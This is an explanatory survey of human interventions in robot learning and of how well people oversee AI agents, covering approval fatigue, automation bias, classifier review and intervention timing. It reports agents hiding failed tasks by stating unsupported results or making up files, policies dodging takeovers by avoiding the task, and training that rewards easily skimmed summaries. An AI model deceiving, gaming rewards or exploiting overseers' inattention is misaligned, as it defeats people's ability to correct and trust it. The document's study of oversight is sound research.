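The disadvantage is that anything the person lets pass counts as acceptable. If they look away while the bowl slips, the training data contain no penalty for the slip. A policy can also avoid takeovers by avoiding the task, like the simulated lander that stayed away from the ground. *RLIF* also requires the robot to act during training, whereas one of the main attractions of imitation learning is that a policy can learn entirely from recordings.

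HIL-SERL, a system published in 2025, combines takeovers with a reward for completing the task. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system keeps its data in two buffers, or stores of recorded steps. The replay buffer receives every step of online training, whoever was in control. The demonstration buffer starts with recorded demonstrations and also receives a copy of each human-controlled step. Each training batch takes half its examples from each buffer.

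This gives the corrections extra weight. Suppose the replay buffer holds 20,000 steps, of which 1,000 are corrections, and the demonstration buffer holds those 1,000 plus 2,000 steps of demonstrations. Each correction step is then about 7.7 times as likely to appear in a batch as each of the robot's own steps. If the replay buffer grows to 100,000 steps while the demonstration buffer stays the same, the ratio rises to about 34, so corrections still appear often in batches as the robot gathers more of its own experience.

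The algorithm uses this data to estimate how much reward each action leads to. A correction shows one way to reach the reward, but the policy can still select a better action that it found by itself.

### Credit for a rescued grasp

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a bowl badly and the bowl starts to slip. A person takes over, saves the bowl and puts it in a drawer, so the run earns a reward of 1. If the learning algorithm passes credit for that success back along the whole run, it will also reward the bad grasp that made the takeover necessary.

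*TORL-VLA* (2026) deals with this problem in a robot that places a cup in a tight holder, closes a latch and puts down an egg. A frozen VLA proposes the movements, using input from touch sensors in the robot's fingertips. During difficult contact, small networks adjust these movements half a second at a time. The networks learn from both the robot's attempts and human takeovers.

The system has two critics, which are networks that estimate the value of an action chunk. The task critic learns in the usual way. Unless the run ends during a chunk of $K$ steps, its training target is

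$$y_{\text{task}} = R + \gamma^K Q_{\text{task}}(\text{next}),$$

where $R$ is the reward earned during the chunk, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q_{\text{task}}(\text{next})$ is the estimated value of what comes next. The intervention-censored critic instead uses

$$y_{\text{ic}} = R - c\,m + (1-m)\,\gamma^K Q_{\text{ic}}(\text{next}).$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the policy controlled most of this chunk and a person controlled most of the next one, and 0 otherwise. When $m$ is 1, the chunk receives a penalty $c$ and the last term disappears, so no later success can count in the chunk's favour.

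In *TORL-VLA*, $c$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $K$ is 10. If the task critic assigns a value of 0.9 to the situation after the slip, because people usually rescue the bowl, its target for the bad grasp is about 0.81, while the censored critic's target is −1. The policy learns to choose actions with high task value, but it receives a penalty when the censored critic rates its adjusted action below the VLA's original one. The person's actions stay in the training data as examples to imitate.

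In the latch task, the censored critic's values averaged −1.00 for chunks just before a takeover and 0.07 for the policy's other chunks. The task critic's averages were much closer, at 0.25 and 0.33. These chunks came from the data used to train the critics, so the result shows that the censored critic learned its targets. It does not measure how well the critic would recognise mistakes in new runs.

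It also seems to have ignored most takeovers. Only 165 chunks in 162 runs met the definition for $m = 1$, whereas the person took over about 11 times per run during the last 100 runs. Many takeovers were probably too short to fill most of a chunk.

Even so, the censored critic appears to have helped. Over the last 50 training runs on the latch, the person controlled 18% of steps with it and 25% without it. In later tests without human help, the system without the critic had two or three fewer successes out of 30 on each part of the task. The complete system finished the whole sequence in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 12 for the VLA π0.5, but much of that gain came from the sense of touch, since the touch-sensitive VLA alone succeeded 21 times.

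If a run includes takeovers, Fang and colleagues instead apply its final success or failure only to the stretch that the policy completes after the last one. The policy's earlier stretches get no outcome label, and the person's actions serve as demonstrations. This also means that if the person rescues the bowl and the policy later drops it, the failure doesn't count against the rescue.

Fang and colleagues' method learns less from a takeover, but a mistaken takeover does less harm. If a supervisor interrupts a good grasp, *TORL-VLA* penalises the grasp, while Fang and colleagues' method leaves it unlabelled. Their complete system, which also gives more weight to actions that make success more likely or faster, raised success rates on three two-armed tasks from 36% to 92%, 44% to 88%, and 12% to 38%. They did not test the credit rule separately.

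Neither approach identifies exactly when the mistake happened. People take time to react, so the chunk just before a takeover may be harmless. In *TORL-VLA*, the critic's estimates can spread part of the penalty to earlier chunks. With its discount, a slip two seconds before the penalised chunk would receive roughly −0.67, and so would other actions around that time, whether or not they contributed to the problem.

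### Trusting some parts of a correction more than others

A person's correction can be precise in some respects and arbitrary in others. For example, someone using a robot arm to plug in a charger has to line the charger up with the socket, but may hold the arm's elbow slightly differently each time. A policy that copies the whole correction will learn the arbitrary parts too.

Zhao and colleagues found that, for an arm with seven joints, the spread of human corrections was about three times as large in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. Their method, BEE, therefore lets the policy depart further from human corrections where people's corrections vary more.

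BEE starts with a frozen VLA that proposes an action. When a person corrects it, the software stores both the proposal and the correction. A separate network, the correction model, learns to predict the average correction and its standard deviation for each component of the action. The learned policy can then adjust the VLA's proposal, subject to

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

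Here, $a_i$ is a component of the policy's action, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted corrected value, $\sigma_i$ is the predicted standard deviation and $D$ is the number of components. If two components differ threefold in $\sigma_i$, the same deviation counts nine times as much in the more consistent one. Within the limit, reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest estimated value, while a further term keeps the action close to the VLA's proposal. The policy can exceed the limit, but training then increases the weight of the constraint in those states.

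Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RLT, an earlier method that trains on human corrections without distinguishing between their components. Both started from the same VLA and had the same amount of robot data. The percentages in brackets are the intervention rates during online training:

| Task | Original VLA | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a phone | 90.0% | 58.3% (22.5%) | 100.0% (12.2%) |
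| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% (62.1%) | 85.0% (17.0%) |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% (85.3%) | 90.0% (65.3%) |
| Placing a bowl, in simulation | 28.3% | 76.7% (26.2%) | 90.0% (27.4%) |

For the phone and cloth tasks, these figures cover only the final, delicate phase. RLT reached 96.7% on the phone task with about three times as much online data, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster.

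When Zhao and colleagues replaced the separate tolerances with a single one, the policy did as well as BEE on the phone task, where success was already near its maximum, but far worse on the snack packet task. This suggests that treating the components separately matters on harder tasks.

Consistent corrections can still be wrong. If the operator always holds the charger a little too far left because of the camera angle, BEE will follow that error closely. The predicted spread is also less reliable where there are few corrections, as the paper acknowledges.

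In the same study, HIL-SERL failed completely on the snack packet and simulated bowl tasks, even though the operator controlled more than 90% of steps. It had to learn each policy from scratch, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a few dozen episodes are far too few for tasks lasting about a minute. Starting from a VLA that can already roughly do the task makes each correction more useful.

### Replacing most of the person's takeovers

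*UniIntervene++* gives most of the work of intervening to software. It builds on HIL-SERL and keeps its learning algorithm, but adds a scheduler that repeatedly chooses between three options:

- The learned policy controls the robot for a limited time.
- Trajectory correction moves the gripper towards a reachable point on the path of a successful demonstration.
- CodePolicy, a programmed routine, estimates where the objects are and combines ready-made movements such as approaching, gripping and holding.

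The scheduler is itself a reinforcement learner. Its reward is the task reward minus a fixed penalty for each use of an automated helper and a further penalty for the time each option takes. It can choose only options that are possible at that moment; CodePolicy, for instance, needs a feasible plan. The steps the helpers control go into both of HIL-SERL's buffers, so the policy learns from them as it would from human corrections. A person can still take over for safety.

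The helpers can succeed so often that the scheduler rarely uses the learned policy, and any improvement in the policy goes undetected. To prevent this, the system regularly reserves a period in which the policy works unassisted. The policy passes this probe if it completes the task or gets far enough along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The unassisted periods get longer after several passes in a row, and shorter if the policy strays too far or a safety problem occurs.

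The tests compared the methods on five tasks with a real arm, using 60 attempts per task after training:

| Task | HIL-SERL: success | HIL-SERL: human control in training | UniIntervene++: success | UniIntervene++: human control in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ring | 83.33% | 39.15% | 88.33% | 0.30% |
| Inserting a tube | 85.00% | 39.65% | 91.67% | 2.58% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 90.00% | 51.68% | 96.67% | 0.96% |
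| Wiping a whiteboard | 85.00% | 63.11% | 86.67% | 0.01% |
| Folding a towel | 75.00% | 76.57% | 85.00% | 0.00% |
| Average | 83.67% | 54.03% | 89.67% | 0.77% |

In an hour of training, a person would control the robot for about 32 minutes with HIL-SERL and 28 seconds with UniIntervene++. UniIntervene, an earlier version of UniIntervene++, had an average success rate of 83.67% and a human intervention rate of 18.84%. It did better than UniIntervene++ at wiping the whiteboard, with 90% success. Another automated method had an average success rate of 73.67% and a human intervention rate of 14.29%.

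HIL-SERL and UniIntervene++ differ in average success by 18 attempts out of 300. The difference is probably not just luck in the test attempts, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The reduction in human control is much larger.

People and automated helpers together still controlled an average of 56.04% of training steps, slightly more than the 54.03% that people controlled with HIL-SERL. Someone also has to supply the programmed routine and be ready to stop the robot, and the intervention rate doesn't include this work.

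The helpers' share did fall as the policy improved. On the ring task, the learned policy's success rose from zero to 88.33% during training, and its share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%. Further tests on the ring and the towel show how much the policy depended on the helpers while it was learning:

| Training setup | Moving a ring | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|
| No helpers and no human corrections | 0% | 0% |
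| Without CodePolicy | 0% | 0% |
| Without trajectory correction | 50% | 47% |
| All options, chosen at random with fixed probabilities | 75% | 80% |
| Full system | 88.33% | 85% |

Without the programmed routine, the robot almost never reached a reward it could learn from. Choosing the options at random still worked fairly well, so access to good helpers seems to matter more than the scheduler's decisions. All the versions with a scheduler used the unassisted probes, so these tests don't show how much the probes contributed.

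### What a falling intervention rate can mean

A falling intervention rate may mean the policy has improved. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the last round of HG-DAgger produced fewer corrections because the car had learned to avoid unsafe situations. But the rate also falls if an automated helper replaces the person, or if the person becomes less attentive and misses problems.

A low intervention rate can accompany a policy that has got worse. On the phone task, Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 7.8% for DAgger and 12.2% for BEE. Yet DAgger's policy succeeded in only 63.3% of attempts, down from 90% before the online training, while BEE's succeeded every time. The paper warns that these rates are not directly comparable across methods. Conversely, BEE's cloth policy reached 90% success even though a person had controlled 65.3% of the training steps.

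For a robot-gated method, the intervention rate depends partly on the method's settings. ThriftyDAgger's thresholds select the most novel and the riskiest 1% of the states already visited, however good the policy is. If the policy improves and the thresholds are recalculated, the robot may request help about as often as before, but for less serious problems. Comparisons also depend on whether the rate counts takeovers or human-controlled steps. In the ring-and-peg task, ThriftyDAgger had fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger but more human-controlled steps.

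As a simplified example, suppose a robot needs help in 50 of 100 runs and the person notices 80% of those, which gives 40 takeovers. A month later, there are only 20 takeovers in 100 runs. The robot may now need help in 25 runs, with the person still noticing 80% of them, or it may still need help in 50, with the person noticing 40%. The robot would succeed alone in 75 runs in the first case, but still only 50 in the second.

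Three measurements taken together would separate the explanations:

| Why the rate fell | Success without help | Steps controlled by automated helpers | Share of necessary takeovers that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | Rises | Steady or falling | Steady |
| A helper replaced the person | May not change | Rises | Steady |
| The person became less attentive | Does not rise | Steady | Falls |

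The most important measure is success without help. Developers can run each saved version of the policy from the same set of starting positions, with the helpers switched off, and count any emergency stop as a failure. *TORL-VLA* does this after training, and Hoque and colleagues report success both with and without human help. The two success rates can differ greatly. In their simulated task, an older robot-gated method called SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with help but only 24 of 100 alone.

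The second measurement requires only a record of who controls each step. The third is harder because a missed problem leaves no takeover to count. A second person could watch recordings that stop before any takeover and mark where help was needed. Developers could also plant errors, as organisations can with human reviewers, by making the robot reach slightly to one side of the bowl at random moments. They would need to keep these errors out of the training data, because a method such as RLIF would otherwise treat any that the supervisor missed as acceptable behaviour.

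## Whether overseers notice errors and act in time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

All of these testers were in the loop, because the command waited for their answer. The case for relying on a human overseer needs five further premises:

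1. The overseer sees the evidence that something is going wrong.
2. They recognise it as an error.
3. They do so early enough for a correction to help.
4. They have the power to intervene and the will to use it.
5. They keep the skill to do all this while the system does more and more of the work.

Seeing, recognising, being in time and acting all have to happen on the same occasion, so

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{seen}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{recognised}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{in time}).$$

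If each of these probabilities is 90%, the overseer stops about 66% of errors. If one of them is 15%, the overseer stops at most 15% of errors, however high the others are. Skill affects whether the probabilities stay the same from year to year.

### What the overseer gets to see

A coding agent produces reasoning, plans, commands and messages between its components, often faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers respond by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They can then miss a mistake when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the error. The agent's own account may not reveal the problem either. In one study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, agents that couldn't complete a task concealed this by reporting unsupported results, substituting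 other sources or making up files.

People also seem to be less involved in complex tasks, where there is more to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions without access to any reviews that customers carried out elsewhere in their systems.

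The planted command was different because all the evidence was on the screen. The testers who approved it either didn't read it properly, didn't recognise the danger or didn't care enough to refuse.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Some of this decline may reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly might also get through more requests.

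In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate alone is little evidence of how closely they read the requests, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents. They may be reading plans more carefully, or may just have more opinions about plans than about individual commands.

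The experimenters also gave the same dangerous commands to auto mode, an automated classifier that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053. The published figures are enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

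Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

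Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for this comparison, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

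### Physicians with wrong advice

The testers may have been inattentive, but attentive experts also miss errors. Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's suggestions, is well documented in medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half received correct recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments scored the answers.

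| | Correct advice | Partly wrong advice | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the second group were right. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with correct recommendations, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score came entirely from the other three, where it would be about 23 points. The physicians didn't have to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

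The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from losing the benefit of a correct recommendation rather than from being misled by a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

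Experience helps overseers catch errors, but even very experienced ones miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

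People may not be able to tell when advice has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* asked 185 medical students to diagnose cases before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so these ratings didn't show whether the AI had helped or hurt a student's accuracy.

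### How far medicine resembles supervising an agent

A physician reading a recommendation is in much the same position as a user reading an agent's proposed plan. Both have a fluent answer in front of them, and accepting it takes less effort than working out their own.

The trial may overstate how well people overseeing agents catch errors, because the physician's job is easier in some ways. All the facts of a written case fit on a page or two and stay the same while the physician thinks. The trial allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while someone approving commands may spend a few seconds on each. Half the recommendations in the second group were wrong, whereas a good agent might make one serious mistake in hundreds of actions. People generally find rare targets harder to spot.

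On the other hand, a programmer can often check an agent's work by running it, while the physicians couldn't order a test on a fictitious patient and see the result. A programmer can also undo many mistakes. The medical trials are good evidence that expertise and training don't remove automation bias, but their percentages don't apply to people overseeing agents.

They also don't show whether overseers act in time, because a physician's diagnosis is due only at the end of the case, while an agent keeps acting as its overseer decides.

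### Disagreement about when to step in

Researchers need to know when an intervention should have come to measure whether it came in time. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three people to mark where someone should have interrupted a coding agent. All three reviewed the same run of 56 actions using the same written rubric, under which interruptions were supposed to be the exception.

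Annotator A flagged 8 actions, B flagged 6 and C flagged 15. No action was flagged by all three. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of actions on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had placed the same number of flags at random. A and B agreed on 48 of 56 actions, or 86%, which sounds high. But they left most actions unflagged, so chance alone would give 78%, and kappa is only 0.35.

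| Pair | Actions both flagged | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.9 | +0.35 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.1 | +0.09 |
| B and C | 0 | 1.6 | −0.18 |

Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for all three annotators together, was 0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators also disagreed about what kind of interruption the agent needed. Annotator C mostly wanted the agent to say what was unclear, and agreement on that category was worse than chance.

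The study covers one run and three annotators, so it can't show how much overseers disagree in general. It also counts flags on neighbouring actions as disagreement, even though an interruption one step later might work just as well. Modgil notes that the annotators and the automated detectors broadly agreed on where the agent struggled, roughly actions 29 to 50. The agent eventually fixed the bug by itself, so it isn't clear that anyone had to interrupt.

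Still, the disagreement matters for anyone who trains or tests a monitor on human judgements, because a monitor that matched A perfectly would score poorly against C. Language models that applied the same rubric were also unstable. One model flagged 6 actions for reflection in one run and 13 in the next, with identical settings.

### Novices and experienced robot operators

Experience explains some of the differences in when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much more of the tunnel the robot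 explored.

Every run contained a planned failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage. The reference time for stepping in was ten seconds after the robot became stuck. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. After interventions by the more experienced groups, but not by the novices, the robot explored significantly more than it did alone.

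The novices had trouble partly because of where they sent the robot. In one tunnel, they and the intermediate operators directed it into a narrow passage without recognising how difficult it was. Yet the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, close to the experts' 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. Only 19 people answered that question.

In another tunnel, the robot explored more on its own than it did after a person intervened. Its only serious mistake came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored, and few participants noticed. Most of the others had already used their one intervention on something the robot could have handled.

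The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Each person completed four runs, but the analysis appears to treat all 108 runs as independent. There were also only five experts. Waiting did little harm in this task because a stuck robot only loses time, but the experts' patience would be a mistake if a bowl were slipping from the robot's grip.

### How often people intervene, and whether they let go

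Studies of real use show how people exercise their power to intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Users could pause the agent or take over at any time. An intervention event is an unbroken stretch of human actions, and three measures describe a user's behaviour over all their tasks:

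$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{intervention events}}{\text{all actions}}, \qquad \text{intensity} = \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}},$$

$$\text{handback rate} = \frac{\text{events after which the agent acts again}}{\text{intervention events}}.$$

Suppose a task takes ten actions, and the user performs the fourth, ninth and tenth. There are two events, so the frequency is 0.2. The intensity is 3/7, or 0.43. The intervention rate used in robotics would be 30%, because its denominator is all ten actions. The handback rate is 0.5, since the agent acts again after the first event but not after the second.

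Guo and colleagues also recorded how late in a task people stepped in, and used these measures to sort the users into four styles:

| Style | How often they intervene | When | Handback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | – | – |
| Takeover | Infrequently | Late | Low |
| Hands-on | Frequently | Fairly late | Medium |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | High |

The sorting method produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so these styles are best read as descriptions of the 20 people studied. The amount of human work is also unclear. The paper's totals of 1,476 human actions and 2,748 agent actions give an intensity of 54%, but its table lists 22% on set tasks and 16% on tasks users chose themselves.

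Users made many interventions for reasons other than catching an error. Some took over because the agent couldn't operate a dropdown menu. Others discovered what they wanted only by watching the agent. A person who had asked for toothpaste might not realise that the brand mattered until the agent picked the wrong one. Nobody could have identified that moment in advance, which may be one reason interventions are hard to predict. The best model that Guo and colleagues trained predicted 8 of 37 interventions in the test data and raised 8 false alarms. It was right on 85.3% of steps, as often as a rule that never predicts an intervention.

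Anthropic's usage data cover far more people but only one product, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%. Interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is the agent's work between receiving a user's message and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and would mean experienced users move from in the loop to on the loop without giving up supervision. But a user who no longer approves actions can only object by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if attention fell. In 32% of a sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck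 or doing too much. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns, but the data don't show how many turns needed correcting.

Users also give up some control through the settings. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

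Overseers can also intervene too often. Medical Economics describes research in which adding a human checker lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people. One suggested cause is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts and is the opposite of automation bias, though the same physician could show both on different cases. An employer judging overseers therefore needs to know how often they overrule the system when it is right, as well as how often they catch its errors.

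### The irony of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out what she called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less its operator practises the task and knows about what is happening. Yet the operator still has to handle whatever the system can't, which is usually the hardest part.

Suppose the person at the kitchen counter takes the joystick forty times a week to rescue a badly gripped bowl. After a year of training, the robot needs help once a month. The person now gets less than 1% as much practice, and the remaining rescues are in situations that even a much better policy can't handle. A developer looking at the intervention rate would see the robot's improvement, but not the person's lost practice or the greater difficulty of the rescues.

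Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, attention fades over a session, and the skill needed to judge the work fades over months or years. Rest can restore attention, but lost skill takes practice to rebuild, and a beginner who always works with an agent may never acquire it.

The evidence for fading attention, such as the decline among Anthropic's testers, is good, but the evidence for lost skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite reviews of overreliance, developers' accounts of their own experience, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Brain activity during an assisted task doesn't show what someone can do later without help, and writing an essay isn't much like supervising an agent.

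Medical screening is a closer test of Bainbridge's argument about practice, because doctors can go back to working without AI. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports such a decline among doctors in Poland. This supports the argument, although a comparison over time may also reflect changes in patients or workload.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight can affect training. Developers may use approvals as evidence that an agent did well. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour such summaries, and users will review the agent's work even less carefully. Approval is then a faulty reward, like the one in the drawer task, which the robot could earn without moving the bowl. This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure its effect in any real system.

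### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for developers and for the organisations that use agents. Besides planted errors, rotation and the other measures discussed in connection with approvals, they suggest:

- asking the reviewer at important moments what assumption the approval rests on
- letting people decide whether to see the AI's answer at all
- having them regularly do the underlying work without AI
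- teaching them to notice when their own attention is slipping
- enforcing breaks, and sending anyone who misses planted errors for a rest or retraining.

The best-supported remedy is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes researchers who found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own. Forming a judgement first adds a few minutes to a diagnosis. With a coding agent, it could mean writing down the right command before reading the agent's, which would remove most of the reason for using the agent. The remedy makes more sense for a few important decisions, such as how to move a database.

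Breaks should help with fatigue, but Anthropic's figures suggest they would raise the refusal rate only from 5% to about 17%, assuming a rested tester is no better than one at the start of a session. Asking people less often may help more. People rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' advice to save people's attention for decisions that need it, although nobody has shown that the rejected plans were the bad ones.

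Training has a mixed record. The physicians' 20-hour course didn't fully protect them, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a follow-up trial of a lighter measure, a behavioural nudge. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to receive six recommendations with or without the nudge, and again made three of the six wrong. The nudge told physicians how accurate the model usually is and marked each recommendation with a colour for confidence. The colours direct attention to the right cases only if confidence is low when the model is wrong. A high-confidence colour beside a wrong diagnosis could make physicians less likely to question it.

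### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The usage data give the objection some support, since experienced users interrupt more often. But the testers' refusals fell as they answered more requests, so practice at approving doesn't by itself make people better at it.

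Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are necessary for oversight but not sufficient, because a tired reader won't use them and an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The medical evidence mostly supports this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of a model's advice had a large effect overall. Physicians who received the model's standard answer scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those without advice, and those who received a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher, though neither difference was statistically significant.

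The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no such agents exist yet, that current rules and safety frameworks call for oversight, and that failures are unavoidable in systems meant to serve people with conflicting needs. They add that developers often align models using ratings from people, who are prone to the same lapses of attention as overseers.

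Anthropic's experiment raises a more immediate version of this objection, which applies even to an imperfectly aligned agent if an automated check catches far more dangerous commands than its user does. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the company's individual and team plans, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The case for asking a person each time now looks weak when the danger is visible in the command itself, but it is stronger for decisions that depend on what the user wants. A classifier may lack the information that the accounts department needs the old database until Friday, but a user who knows this can reject a plan to delete it on Thursday.

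## Correcting an agent in words

The user who knows about the accounts department could write "wait until Friday before deleting the old database" and let the agent carry on, instead of rejecting the whole plan. This is a language correction, a sentence from a supervisor that changes how an agent carries out its task.

A coding agent works in text, so it can add a written correction to its history and continue, but a robot arm has to turn the correction into movement. If the gripper stops above a bowl's rim and a person says "go lower", the system has to work out how much lower and for how long, and whether to do the same next time. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026) reviewed 105 papers on language in robots and found evidence involving closed-loop feedback, given during a task, in only 30.

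### Where a sentence can enter

Robot systems use a correction in at least five ways, and they differ in what the robot keeps afterwards:

| The sentence becomes | Example | What the robot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A new instruction to a low-level policy | Yell At Your Robot, RT-H | Nothing, unless developers also train on the correction |
| A change to a program | ARCHITECT | A written skill that later programs can use |
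| A bias on the actions | CorrectVLA | A bias that software can replay, with the policy unchanged |
| Training data | OLAF | Changed policy parameters |
| A cost for choosing between actions | OopsieRecover | A stored cost, with the policy unchanged |

OLAF, from *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), was an early system of the fourth kind. A person stops the robot and says, for example, that it should move closer to the cup. A language model chooses better actions for the moments before the stop, and the policy trains on those actions.

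### Sentences as commands

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, divide the work between two policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy looks at the camera images and chooses an instruction, such as "pick up the bag". A low-level policy turns the instruction and the current images into arm movements. When a person speaks, their words $\ell^{\text{user}}$ replace the high-level policy's instruction $\ell^{H}$:

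$$a_t \sim \begin{cases}\pi_L(a \mid o_t, \ell^{\text{user}}) & \text{if the person intervenes}\\ \pi_L(a \mid o_t, \ell^{H}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The low-level policy $\pi_L$ keeps using its observations $o_t$, so the arm stays under closed-loop control while it follows the person's words. The software saves each correction with the images from that moment and from the two seconds before, to allow for the person's reaction time. Developers then train the high-level policy on these examples and leave the low-level policy frozen. This is much like HG-DAgger, except that the person makes corrections with sentences instead of joystick movements.

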